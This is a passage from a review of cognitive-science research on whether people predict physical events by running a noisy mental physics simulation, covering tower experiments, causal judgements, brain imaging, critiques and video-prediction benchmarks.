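Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, define the engine as a function Φ that turns the state of a scene at one moment into a distribution over its states a moment later:

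s(t+1) ~ Φ(s(t))

The state s is a list of objects, each with a shape, a position, a velocity, and properties that can't be seen directly, such as mass and friction. The engine applies Φ repeatedly to predict further ahead. A *query* then extracts an answer from the resulting state. The same query, such as "Where is the ball?", can be applied to the scene now or two seconds from now, so one simulator can answer many different questions.

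The outline below simplifies the version that Battaglia and colleagues tested.

```
for each run:
    copy the scene, shifting every block slightly at random
    choose a small random push, such as a bump or a breeze
    give each block its mass
    for each short time step:
        apply gravity, friction and the push
        move the blocks
        where two blocks collide, change their motion
    answer the query for this run
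average the answers over all the runs
```

Three numbers control the runs: σ is the observer's typical error in judging each block's position, φ is the size of the pushes the observer considers possible, and μ is how many times heavier the heavy blocks are than the light ones. In this version, all the randomness enters before the blocks start to move. Smith and colleagues describe a later experiment by Smith and Vul in which people predicted where a bouncing ball would go while it was out of sight. To match those predictions, the model also needed noise at every time step and extra noise at every bounce.

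The engine has to compute each state from the one before, whereas a physicist would try to solve Newton's equations for the final state directly. The engine can also handle scenes that the physicist's method can't, since no general formula predicts how even three colliding objects will move. Simulating in steps introduces some inaccuracy. For example, the software Battaglia and colleagues used does not explicitly enforce the conservation of energy.

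A rule of thumb such as "tall towers fall" gives an answer directly from a scene's appearance, without representing any motion. It is quick to apply, but it doesn't specify which way the tower will fall or what will happen if someone kicks the table.

A person could also predict what will happen by remembering how similar scenes turned out. Smith and colleagues report that this works well in simple cases. When the task is to judge which of two colliding objects is heavier, a weighted average of only 50 remembered collisions performs about as well as people do. People's success on such a simple task is therefore poor evidence that they use simulation. Memory is a less plausible explanation for their judgments about towers of blocks, because there are so many possible arrangements that a new tower may not resemble any they have seen.

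### One tower, five runs

Suppose three identical blocks, each 10 cm wide, form a stack that leans to the right. The centre of the middle block is 3 cm to the right of the bottom block's centre, and the centre of the top block is 6 cm to the right of it. To keep the arithmetic short, two tipping rules can replace the many small time steps of a real simulator:

- The top block falls if its centre is more than 5 cm from the centre of the middle block.
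- The top two blocks fall together if their shared centre of mass is more than 5 cm from the centre of the bottom block.

The actual distances are 3 cm and 4.5 cm, so the tower stands. But an observer does not know the positions exactly. With a typical error of 2 cm per block, five runs might look like this.

| Run | Bottom block (cm) | Middle block (cm) | Top block (cm) | Top from middle (cm) | Top two from bottom (cm) | Blocks that fall |
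|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual tower | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Five of the 15 simulated blocks fall, so the answer to "Will it fall?" is 0.33. Exact physics gives 0. The same five runs also give the answer to "Which way?", which is to the right, because every block that falls goes that way.

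The simulation can predict a different outcome when a block's mass changes, without needing a new rule. If the top block were ten times as heavy as the others, the combined centre of mass of the top two blocks would move to 5.7 cm, and the tower would fall even without noise.

### The tower experiments

Battaglia and colleagues built their model from the Open Dynamics Engine, an existing program for simulating rigid objects. In their first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely each was to fall. They rated every tower six times and, after each rating, saw what the tower would really do.

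The towers were difficult to judge, and people were right only 66% of the time when the researchers converted their ratings to yes-or-no answers. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the noisy engine's predictions but only 0.64 with those of exact physics. The noisy engine fit best with a σ of 0.2, meaning an error of a fifth of a block's shorter side, and with pushes about as strong as a light tap.

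One tower in the set would stand, but it was so delicately balanced that almost any small change would bring it down. With noise, the engine's runs started from slightly different arrangements, and nearly all of them ended in collapse. People also rated the tower among the least stable in the set, a mistake that an engine without noise cannot reproduce.

The feedback does not explain the results. People did not improve over the six rounds, and the average ratings of ten new people who received no feedback correlated at 0.95 with those of the original group.

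Battaglia and colleagues chose σ and φ to fit these same ratings, which makes the correlation of 0.92 weaker evidence for their model. Nearby values also fitted well, because misjudging a block's position and imagining a small push have similar effects on a tower. The experiment therefore shows that people allow for uncertainty, but not how much of it comes from vision and how much from imagined pushes.

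The later experiments are a better test because they mostly kept the same settings. In the second experiment, ten people turned a line to show which way they thought each tower would fall. Their average answer was within 45 degrees of the engine's prediction for 89% of the towers.

The third and fourth experiments repeated the two questions with blocks of two colours, where blocks of one colour were ten times as heavy as blocks of the other. Some towers came in pairs that had the same shape but different blocks marked as heavy. A rule based only on shape would give both towers in a pair the same answer, but people's answers changed between them. These changes correlated with the engine's at 0.73 for whether the tower would fall and 0.50 for the direction. The best-fitting mass ratio was 8, and the true ratio of 10 fit almost as well.

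The fifth experiment used red and yellow blocks on a table. Ten people imagined a bump hard enough to knock at least one block to the floor, and judged which colour was more likely to fall off. Battaglia and colleagues combined 12 arrangements of blocks with five tables, four of which had raised obstacles along some edges. Sometimes an arrow showed where the bump would come from; otherwise, people had to consider every direction. For this task, the researchers increased φ to match the bumps people had seen in practice trials.

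In each experiment, they compared the full engine with control models that lacked one of its parts.

| Task | Correlation of full engine with people | Correlation of control models with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 without noise |
| 2. Which direction? | 0.80 | 0.61 without noise |
| 3. Will it fall, with two masses? | 0.80 | 0.63 if all blocks weigh the same |
| 4. Which direction, with two masses? | 0.78 | 0.41 if all blocks weigh the same |
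| 5. Bump from any direction | 0.89 | 0.68 without obstacles |
| 5. Bump from a marked direction | 0.86 | 0.64 without obstacles, 0.82 without the arrow, 0.58 without either |

The full engine's correlation was 0.86. Every control was reliably worse except the model that ignored the arrow, which had a correlation of 0.82. The obstacles are therefore much better evidence for simulation than the arrow is. People accounted for how a raised edge would stop a sliding block, even though they had little practice with such tables.

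Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from combinations of visible features, such as the number, position and height of the blocks. These combinations did worse than the engine in all five experiments and in a follow-up where every tower had the same height. They also had to be refitted for each task. This is good evidence against simple rules of thumb, but it covers only the features the researchers thought of. The engine also had an advantage because it received the true layout of the blocks, with some noise added, and did not have to work it out from a picture.

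### A handful of simulations

Smith and colleagues report that the tower model used the average of 48 runs. Battaglia and colleagues estimated how many runs a person uses from how much the person's answers varied, since an average of fewer runs varies more from one occasion to the next. People's answers varied about as much as they would if each judgement relied on three to seven runs.

Smith and colleagues describe another estimate of the number of runs, based on response times. People took longer to predict whether a ball would go through a hole when the engine's runs were almost evenly divided between the two outcomes. A model that keeps running simulations until the results favor one answer strongly enough could explain the delays, with an average of two to four runs per decision. Many other theories of choice would also predict slower answers to harder questions, so this result is more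 useful for estimating the number of runs than for showing that people run simulations.

Using so few runs can help a person who has many decisions to make, because each decision takes less time. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis by Vul and colleagues in which a single sample was sometimes the best choice.

### Shortcuts from video games

A video game's physics engine has to simulate crashes and collapsing walls in real time on a cheap processor. The results only need to look right to a player, so the engine can take shortcuts. In *Mind Games* (2017), Ullman, Spelke and colleagues argue that the mind faces a similar problem and may have arrived at similar shortcuts. If so, these shortcuts should produce particular mistakes and habits in human perception.

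Game engines treat walls and floors as *static*, meaning that no force can move them, so they don't have to calculate how each falling cup affects the Earth. Ullman and colleagues use this to explain an experiment in which children and adults stood in a room whose walls moved. The participants swayed or lost their balance, as if they assumed the walls were fixed and concluded that they were falling. Three-month-old infants who see a hand lift the top of a two-part object likewise expect the whole object to rise, but do not expect the floor to rise with it.

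A game engine treats a movable object at rest as *asleep* and does not update it until something hits it. When a rolling billiard ball strikes a resting one, people say that the rolling ball made the other move, but rarely that the resting ball made the first one stop, although Newton's laws apply to both balls in the same way. In a game engine, the collision wakes the resting ball at once, whereas the rolling ball goes to sleep later, if at all. Ullman and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why people see a cause in only one direction.

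Games also store two versions of each object. A rubber duck has a detailed *shape* for display and a crude *body*, perhaps just a box, for working out collisions. This might explain a result with infants. A toy duck and a toy truck appear in turn from behind a screen, and the screen then drops to reveal only one toy. One-year-olds are surprised, but younger infants are not, even though ten-month-olds can tell a duck from a truck when both are visible. The younger infants may be tracking the toys by their bodies, which could be nearly identical. The same shortcut could produce some adult illusions. A roly-poly toy rights itself because its weight is at the bottom. A simulator that replaced it with a simple body of even density would put the centre of mass too high and predict, as people do, that the toy would stay on its side.

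Most of these findings are older than the theory, and an analogy with so many parts can be made to fit many results after the fact. The analogy is best supported where it predicts something less obvious. If infants track crude bodies, they should notice when a solid object turns into a liquid but miss a change between two solids of similar shape. Ullman and colleagues cite a study in which young children noticed a toy duck turning into goo but not a toy car turning into a shoe. Ullman and colleagues do not expect every part of a game engine to have a counterpart in the mind. They also acknowledge that people find spinning objects hard to simulate and can solve some problems without simulation. Later experiments have challenged the theory more directly.

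*Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* (2025) also builds on *Mind Games*, making the broader argument that the mind separates simulating objects from picturing them, as a game does. It applies this distinction to aphantasia, the inability to form mental images. On this view, a person might work out where a ball will go without picturing it.

### Running the engine backwards to infer mass

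Like the tug-of-war program, the engine can also reason from an outcome back to a hidden cause, such as an object's mass. Suppose a tower of purple and green blocks is standing, and one colour is much heavier. If the tower stands in seven of ten runs with heavy purple blocks but in only two of ten with heavy green ones, Bayes' rule gives

P(purple heavier | tower stands) = 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.78

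where 0.5 is the prior probability of each colour being the heavy one.

In *Inferring Mass in Complex Scenes by Mental Simulation*, Hamrick, Battaglia and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can make this inference. They chose 20 tower shapes that would stand if one colour was heavier and fall if the other was. In the first part of the experiment, people knew which blocks were heavy and judged whether each tower would fall. In the second part, the blocks had new colours, and people watched each tower fall or stay up and then said which colour was heavier.

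Participants correctly judged which colour of block was heavier 81.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They saw only one tower for each pair of colours, and if it stayed up, there was no collision from which to infer the masses. Accuracy was not reliably above chance on 9 of the 40 combinations of shape and mass, and Hamrick and colleagues suspect that some of those towers gave little useful information.

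Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the engine's simulated probabilities with people's own predictions of whether the towers would fall. With these predictions as input, Bayes' rule predicted people's answers about mass with high accuracy. This suggests that people use the same knowledge to predict outcomes and to infer their causes. It does not show that the knowledge comes from simulation, because any reliable way of predicting falls would supply the probabilities Bayes' rule needs.

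Inferring hidden properties such as mass from observed motion also takes a lot of computation. Comparing two possible mass ratios requires only a few simulations of each, but Smith and colleagues note that general inference methods run the simulator hundreds or thousands of times, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that people use only a handful of simulations. One solution is to use quick pattern recognition to suggest a likely mass and simulation to check it. Smith and colleagues report that these mixed models match people better than either method alone, so even supporters of the physics engine account do not expect people to rely on simulation alone.

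### Running it counterfactually to judge causes

Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls into a goal. Whether A caused the goal seems to depend on where B was going before the collision. In Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, the engine removes A from the scene and runs the rest again. The more likely it is that the outcome would then have been different, the stronger the causal judgement. A was clearly a cause if B misses the goal in nine of ten runs without A, but made little difference if B still scores in nine of the ten.

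The main rival view holds that people look only at what actually happened, such as the direction of the forces when the balls met. To test between the two views, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people pairs of clips in which the actual events were identical but what would have happened without the collision differed. For example, one clip might have a brick on B's original path and the other might not. In both clips, A knocks B off that path and into the goal before B would reach the brick's position, but without A, B would have missed in the clip with the brick and scored in the other. People's causal judgements differed greatly within the pairs, which a theory based only on the actual events cannot explain.

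Gerstenberg and others had earlier looked for signs of the simulation itself, in an experiment that Smith and colleagues describe. Participants watched two balls collide and judged whether ball A had caused ball B to enter a goal or prevented it from doing so. An eye tracker showed that they looked along the path B would have taken without A, although nobody had told them to think about it. People who only had to judge what had actually happened did not look there. This is some of the most direct evidence that people work through an imagined course of events. But following the path of a single ball with the eyes requires much less physics than predicting how ten blocks will collapse.

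Removing a cause does not always change whether something happens. Gerstenberg and colleagues discuss two children, Billy and Suzy, whose stones hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. Without Billy's stone, the bottle would still have shattered, yet most people would call his throw a cause. The model therefore also tests whether the cause affected *how* the outcome came about. Billy's throw passes this test because the bottle would have broken slightly differently without his stone. The added test makes the model more accurate but less simple than the original idea of removing a ball and rerunning the simulation.

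### Physical reasoning in the brain

If people have a physics engine, some part of the brain should represent the masses and positions of objects and use them to predict events. Researchers have looked for this part mainly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. In a typical experiment, people view a tower of coloured blocks and judge either where it will fall or which colour has more blocks. Both tasks use the same pictures and are about equally hard, so extra activity during the first should reflect physical reasoning.

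*Intuitive Physical Reasoning in the Human Brain* (Kanwisher, 2025) reviews experiments that found such activity in parts of the parietal and frontal lobes, towards the top of the brain. These regions respond more to videos of physical events than to videos of people interacting. Later studies used *decoding*, in which a computer learns to tell from the pattern of activity what a person is looking at. *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain* (Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher, 2019) reports that an object's mass could be decoded even when its material, friction and type of motion changed, so the regions probably don't just respond to certain kinds of movement. Other experiments decoded whether an arrangement of objects was stable.

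The most relevant fMRI result comes from Pramod and colleagues (2025). According to Kanwisher, they could decode from these regions whether two objects were touching, and could use the activity evoked by seeing a collision to identify one that people only expected. Kanwisher considers this the most telling evidence so far, because a simulator would represent a future collision much as it represents a present one.

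Brain scans are too slow to show when such a prediction arises. Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, recorded from electrodes in the parietal lobe of a man with paralysis while he watched short videos adapted from the 2025 work. In each video, a cylinder rolled towards a bowl or a cube flew towards a mug, and either hit or missed it. About 400 milliseconds before contact, the neural activity began to show which would happen. A decoder trained on the rolling cylinder also worked for the flying cube, and vice versa. This generalisation came from the cells that had responded more strongly to physical tasks in other tests. The detailed recordings come from one person and a patch of brain 4 mm across, so they show that such signals exist but not how common they are.

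It is less certain that these regions are specialised for physics. Pramod and Kanwisher (2026), in *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, report that the regions are at least partly separate from a neighbouring network that supports difficult thinking of all kinds. But *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects* (2026) found that regions that respond more strongly to moving objects also respond more strongly when people have to remember more locations on a grid. The stronger this response was, the better people did on the memory task. The overlap doesn't refute the simulation theory, because a simulator would need to keep track of where things are. But some of the activity may reflect memory for locations instead of physical reasoning.

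Other brain regions also carry physical information. *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network* (2024) describes evidence that early visual areas represent events people infer but do not see. Pramod and Kanwisher's overview includes recordings by Arun from an object recognition area in monkeys, where cells began to encode the mass of objects after the animals had handled them. Kanwisher, by contrast, reports that the corresponding pathway in humans does not behave like a physics engine. The difference could be due to the species, the experience of handling the objects or the greater precision of electrodes.

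Scans also don't show that a region is necessary for a task. *Precise functional connections between the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and areas recruited for physical inference* (2022) notes that damage within these areas can impair mechanical reasoning. It can also disturb skilled movement, which makes the cause of the reasoning problems harder to identify. Pramod and Kanwisher still list whether these areas are necessary as an open question.

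The larger difficulty is that a correct prediction does not require simulation. In the collision videos, an object on course to hit already moves differently from one on course to miss. A brain area that had learned to recognise a collision course would also signal the outcome early, and might do so for both rolling and flying objects. To show simulation, researchers would need to find intermediate states in which the object's represented position moves step by step ahead of its real position. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025) identifies this step-by-step updating as central to the debate. Bougou and colleagues say their recordings do not resolve it.

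## Where people's physical judgements depart from simulation

People's mistakes can be better evidence of whether they simulate physical events than their correct predictions, since a simulator should make only certain kinds of mistake. Critics of the intuitive physics engine have therefore looked for errors that a simulator should never make, and for everyday problems that it would solve slowly or not at all.

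### Problems that suit rules better

In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, Davis and Marcus (2014) accept that people sometimes simulate, but argue that simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning. In one of their examples, someone violently shakes a closed box of objects. To predict by simulation that the objects will still be in the box afterwards, a person would have to follow every collision, which takes more work as the number of objects, the complexity of their shapes and the violence of the shaking increase. A person who instead applies the rule that objects stay in a closed container can answer immediately.

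An updated version of the critique, *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021), adds the example of a locked suitcase with a shirt inside. An airline loses the suitcase on the way to Chicago, and it turns up three days later in Dallas, battered but still locked. Its owner can be sure the shirt is inside. Simulating the journey would require knowing what forces acted on the suitcase, and the owner has no idea where it went or how it was handled. The owner could simulate thousands of possible journeys, but this seems an unlikely way to reach such an obvious conclusion.

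Even when a problem suits simulation, someone has to decide what to include in the model. A weight on a string can swing, spin or get tangled, and a programmer might treat the string as a fixed distance, a thin curve or a flexible solid, depending on the question. Davis and Marcus argue that choosing a suitable simplification is itself a difficult reasoning task, which the physics engine does not explain.

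One experiment by supporters of simulation also shows people using a different method. Smith, Dechter and colleagues asked people to watch a ball bouncing around a table and predict whether it would reach a red or a green target first. A noisy simulator matched most of the answers. On some tables, however, every possible path reached the same target first, and Davis and Marcus point out that people found the answer on these tables much earlier than the simulator predicted.

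Supporters of the simulation theory have long allowed for such exceptions, so the two sides mainly disagree about how common they are. The stronger objection is that the theory does not specify in advance which problems people will simulate, so its supporters can attribute any judgement that doesn't fit the simulation to a rule.

### Judging two events likelier than one

Two events together can never be more probable than either of them alone. People often judge otherwise, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. In a classic study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a woman concerned with social justice, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

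In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) found the same error in physical judgements. Sixty people watched animations in which a pink sphere dropped towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew towards the sphere. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, before the two could collide. Eight of the scenes appeared twice, with other scenes in between. People judged how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass in one showing, and how likely the cannonball was to hit the sphere and the sphere then to end up on the grass in the other. On average, they gave 37.4% for the sphere ending up on the grass and 44.7% for it being hit and then ending up on the grass.

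A single set of simulations cannot produce these answers. Suppose a person runs the scene ten times, and the sphere lands on the grass in six runs, five of them after a hit. The person should answer 60% for landing on the grass and 50% for landing there after a hit. Every run that counts towards the second answer also counts towards the first, so the second can never be higher. If the person ran a few new simulations for each question, chance could reverse the order on a particular scene, but not consistently. In the experiment, 72% of participants rated the combined event higher on average.

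Two further experiments checked whether the wording or the choice of scene was responsible.

| Scene | People | Average rating of single event | Average rating of both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and sphere | 60 | 37.4% | 44.7% |
| Cannonball and sphere, three wordings | 180 | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| Two balls flying towards a bucket | 100 | 33.1% | 43.2% |
| One ball that might bounce off a backstop into a tube | 100 | 31.0% | 34.7% |
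| Block tower with one block of unknown weight | 100 | 40.0% | 44.8% |

The error was about the same size when the question asked whether "both will happen" and named the grass first. This counts against the possibility that participants read "and" as "or", or thought the question was how likely the grass was *if* the cannonball hit. The tower scenes are a particular problem for the simulation theory because they resemble those that Battaglia and colleagues used to support it. However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that some kinds of physical scene do not seem to produce the error.

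### Simulating only part of the scene

A simulator could make this error if it left something out. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, suggest that people move forward only the objects that seem relevant to the question. A question about the cannonball hitting the sphere makes people simulate both. A question about the sphere and the grass does not mention the cannonball, so people sometimes forget to move it. Their model gives the judged probability of the grass as

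P(G) = s × [P(H) × P(G | H) + (1 − P(H)) × P(G | no H)] + (1 − s) × P(G | no H)

where G is the sphere landing on the grass, H is the cannonball hitting it, and s is the probability that a person simulates the cannonball when the question does not mention it. The judged probability of both events is P(H) × P(G | H), because that question always brings the cannonball in.

Suppose the sphere starts above the hole and the cannonball has a 90% chance of hitting the sphere. The sphere lands on the grass 90% of the time if it is hit, but only 5% of the time if it isn't. The probability that it is hit and lands on the grass is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Full simulation gives a probability of 0.815 for landing on the grass, which is correctly a little higher. If people leave out the cannonball 13% of the time when judging whether the sphere will land on the grass, their average answer falls to about 0.72.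 This is a conjunction error because it is lower than the 0.81 probability of both events.

The model also predicts that the error should disappear when the sphere starts above the grass, because the sphere will probably land there anyway and forgetting the cannonball matters less. Bass and colleagues tested 60 people on 15 scenes that combined five starting positions with three paths for the cannonball. Over all the scenes, people correctly rated the combined event lower, by about 6 percentage points. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it 9 points higher. The best-fitting value of s was 0.87, and the model's predictions of the difference correlated with people's answers at 0.91.

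This is a good reply because it explains both the error and its absence with one adjustable number. But the model's inputs were people's own ratings of how likely a hit was and what would follow with or without one. The fit therefore shows that people combine these estimates as if they sometimes ignored the cannonball, but it doesn't show that the estimates came from simulation. People also made the error in some starting positions where the model predicted little or none. Bass and colleagues tested only the cannonball scenes. In the towers, it is less obvious what a person could leave out, because they can't answer the tower question by simulation without moving all the blocks.

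### Missing blocks and reversed events

*Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (2021), by the researchers who found the conjunction error, argues that any simulation theory must make three commitments and that people violate all of them. A simulator must track every object that affects the result, move all the objects forward on the same clock, and give probabilities that obey the rules of probability. An earlier conference version, *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2019), describes the experiments on objects and time.

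In a test of whether people keep track of objects, 100 people saw an unstable tower of ten blocks and had to pick the real result of its collapse from pictures of four piles. The other three piles contained the wrong blocks, for example because a block was missing or had a different shape. On average, people chose correctly on 6.3 of 14 trials, where guessing would give 3.5. Even when each wrong pile lacked three blocks, they were right only 69% of the time. When one block had changed shape, they were right 19% of the time, which is below chance.

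If people had simulated each of the ten blocks and could inspect the result, they should have done much better. But the standing tower stayed on the screen, and a patient participant could have found many of the answers by counting blocks, without any physics, so the low scores may partly reflect how carefully people compared the pictures. People may also be unable to report every detail of a simulation, although Ludwin-Peery and colleagues find it odd that someone could foresee a tower's collapse but not what happens to one of its blocks.

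Another possibility is that people simplify the tower before simulating it. Zhu, Hamrick and colleagues propose in *A resource-rational model of physical abstraction for efficient mental simulation* that people group objects into a smaller number of chunks when a scene has too many. A person who treated the top half of a tower as one lump could predict which way it would fall without knowing how many blocks it contained. This would explain why people predict well but remember the blocks poorly. It would also mean that the ten-block engine is more detailed than people's mental simulation.

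In the experiment on time, people watched two-second clips of separate chains of events, such as two balls rolling down their own sets of ramps, and predicted which ball would hit the ground first. The researchers designed the scenes so that the ball that would land second seemed to be ahead, and people often got the order wrong. A simulator that moved both balls at the same time should usually get the order right, but a person who imagined one ball and then the other could easily lose track of it.

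### One imagined ball at a time

There is now direct evidence that people imagine objects one after another. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) reports nine experiments with 313 people. Participants watched one or two balls bounce until the balls vanished, then imagined the rest of the motion and estimated when each ball would have hit the ground. Their estimates were close to the correct times with one ball, but their responses changed greatly with two.

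Balaban and Ullman compared two models of the task. A *parallel* model moves both balls together, and a *serial* model moves one at a time. Suppose ball A should land 1 second after it vanishes and ball B after 1.2 seconds. A parallel simulator would give roughly those times. A simple serial simulator that finished A before starting B would put B's landing at about 2.2 seconds. The serial model fitted people's responses better.

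Further experiments showed that the limit did not come from having to make two responses. It remained when the balls passed behind an object in a natural way or when their motion was extremely simple. Strong cues that made the two balls seem to belong together reduced the effect but did not remove it. People did much better when both balls stayed visible. Offering them more money for accuracy made little difference. Ullman, who also helped develop the game-engine theory, said the result surprised him in the Harvard Gazette article *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination*. He and Balaban had expected a limit of three or four objects.

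The result is hard to reconcile with an engine that moves ten blocks together. The blocks in a collapsing tower push on one another continuously, so a simulator can't finish with one before starting on the next. Davis and Marcus had raised this problem earlier, using a study by Mary Hegarty in which people worked out the motion of a chain of pulleys one connection at a time.

Defenders of simulation can respond in at least two ways. People might treat several blocks as one object, as Zhu and colleagues propose, and the benefit of grouping cues gives this some support. Or the engine might work quickly and unconsciously, with a larger capacity than deliberate imagination. This is possible, but it needs separate evidence and weakens the connection between the engine and the experience of picturing a scene. The evidence so far supports the tower model better as a description of people's judgements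 than of how they reach them.

### Curved tubes and falling objects

Researchers knew about large errors in physical reasoning long before anyone proposed a mental physics engine. In the 1980s, Michael McCloskey and others found that many people expect a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving, although it continues in a straight line if nothing pushes it sideways. Many also think that an object dropped from a moving aeroplane falls straight down, although it keeps the plane's forward motion. Random noise can't easily explain such errors, because noise should produce mistakes in both directions.

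Smith and colleagues reply that these studies used abstract diagrams or asked people to explain physical principles. They suggest that people handle such tasks with a separate system that reasons with explicit rules, some of them wrong, and use the engine for more realistic tasks. On this account, a person can catch a ball easily and still hold a false belief about how balls move.

The best evidence for two systems comes from experiments on a swinging pendulum whose string someone cuts. When people draw the path of the weight after the cut, they do very badly. When they place a bucket to catch it, they are much more accurate, although the physics is the same. An older study by Schwartz, which Davis and Marcus also describe, used a narrow glass and a wide one filled to the same height. People had to say which must tilt further before the water pours out. Of 20 people who answered without imagining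 the movement, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tilting the glasses did much better, which suggests that simulation can reach knowledge that their explicit beliefs lack. (The answer is the narrow glass.)

Davis and Marcus conclude instead from the pendulum case that if a change in the form of the answer can stop people from simulating, the theory has little power to predict what they will do in a new task. They also doubt that diagrams cause most errors, and quote the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced scuba diver who once slipped off a boat while wearing her own lead weight belt and carrying two more, and sank at once. The situation was real and the equipment familiar, but the accident may only show that people do not always run a simulation when they should.

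The conjunction error is a more serious problem for the two-system reply, because it occurs with moving scenes that should engage the engine. Bass and colleagues suggest that partial simulation might also explain some of the older errors. Someone who simulated an object falling from a plane but left out its forward speed would imagine it falling straight down. Supporters of simulation can therefore explain the same mistake by either a false rule or an incomplete simulation, and no experiment described here distinguishes between them.

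### Choosing between simulation and rules

Many researchers now think that people use both methods, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports no strong consensus on the right framework. A mixed theory has to explain when people use each method. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) propose that people look for a good enough answer at the lowest effort. Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, summarise the proposal as a formula:

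S* = arg max E[U(S, T) − C(S, T)]

Here T is the task, S is a strategy, U is how useful its answer is likely to be, and C is the effort it requires. The best strategy, S*, has the highest expected usefulness minus effort.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points. Simulation is right 90% of the time and takes 3 points of effort, so its expected value is 9 − 3 = 6. A rule is right 70% of the time and takes 0.5 points of effort, so its expected value is 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, and the person should use the rule. For a jumbled tower where the rule is right only 55% of the time, its expected value drops to 5, and simulation becomes the better choice.

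This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Research on rules often used balance beams, where people can simply compare the weights on each side. Research on simulation used complicated towers, where simple rules are hard to apply. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum therefore tested people on more realistic balance beams, where they had to judge weight from an object's shape or material.

Simulation also takes more computation the longer it runs. In *A Simulation-Heuristics Dual-Process Model for Intuitive Physics*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict how far a container of marbles must tilt before the marbles pour out. A simulation model matched people's errors when the required simulation was short, but beyond a certain length a simple linear rule matched them better. This result connects the change of method to something researchers can measure, which is the kind of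 evidence the critics asked for.

People might also combine simulation and abstraction within a single problem, as Sosa and colleagues (2025) propose. In Wang and colleagues' description of this type of model, a person simulating a scene can save effort by using rules for the parts that rules can resolve. For example, someone following a ball might extend its path in a straight line to the next wall, then simulate only the bounce.

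Mixed theories fit more of the evidence than simulation alone, but they are harder to refute. With two methods and an adjustable penalty for effort, a modeller can explain many patterns of answers after seeing them, so the theory is informative only if researchers measure or fix the penalties beforehand. It also has to explain how a person can estimate which method will work better without trying both, since trying both would waste the effort the choice is meant to save.

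### Prediction learned from video

Neural networks offer a different kind of rival model, with neither a built-in engine nor explicit rules. They can learn to predict missing or future parts of videos without being told that the world contains solid objects. One such network, Meta's V-JEPA, predicts an internal summary of the missing part instead of its exact pixels. If this training produced human-like expectations about objects, people might have acquired theirs in a similar way.

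Researchers can examine these expectations with a *violation-of-expectation test*, adapted from experiments on infants. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, such as a ball passing through a wall. For a network that predicts video, the equivalent of surprise is *prediction error*, the difference between its prediction and the actual video. The network passes if its error is larger for an impossible event than for a closely matched possible one.

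Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built a test from realistic computer-generated videos in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or goes straight on. The ball can go straight on only if the path is clear and change course only if the brick is there, so a network can't succeed by preferring one kind of movement. The videos cover four principles, which are that objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their form, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other.

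The table compares scores on this test and its simpler predecessor, IntPhys. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the systems are video predictors, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is a language model that also accepts video, and it was tested by asking it whether each event was plausible.

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
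| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

V-JEPA's score on the first test shows that a network can learn some basic expectations about objects from prediction alone. The second test shows that these expectations did not carry over well to realistic scenes with moving cameras and objects hidden for longer. Limited memory may explain some of this failure. The video predictors typically process 16 to 32 frames at a time, and if a network has lost track of a hidden object, its prediction error will not rise when the object fails to reappear. The scores date from August 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so these results do not establish a limit on what video prediction can learn.

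A perfect score at noticing impossible events, such as a ball passing through a brick, would not show that a network reasons about physics as people do. Predicting how a tower will fall, or what would have happened without a collision, is much harder. A serious alternative to the physics engine would also have to match people's answers to those questions, including their mistakes.

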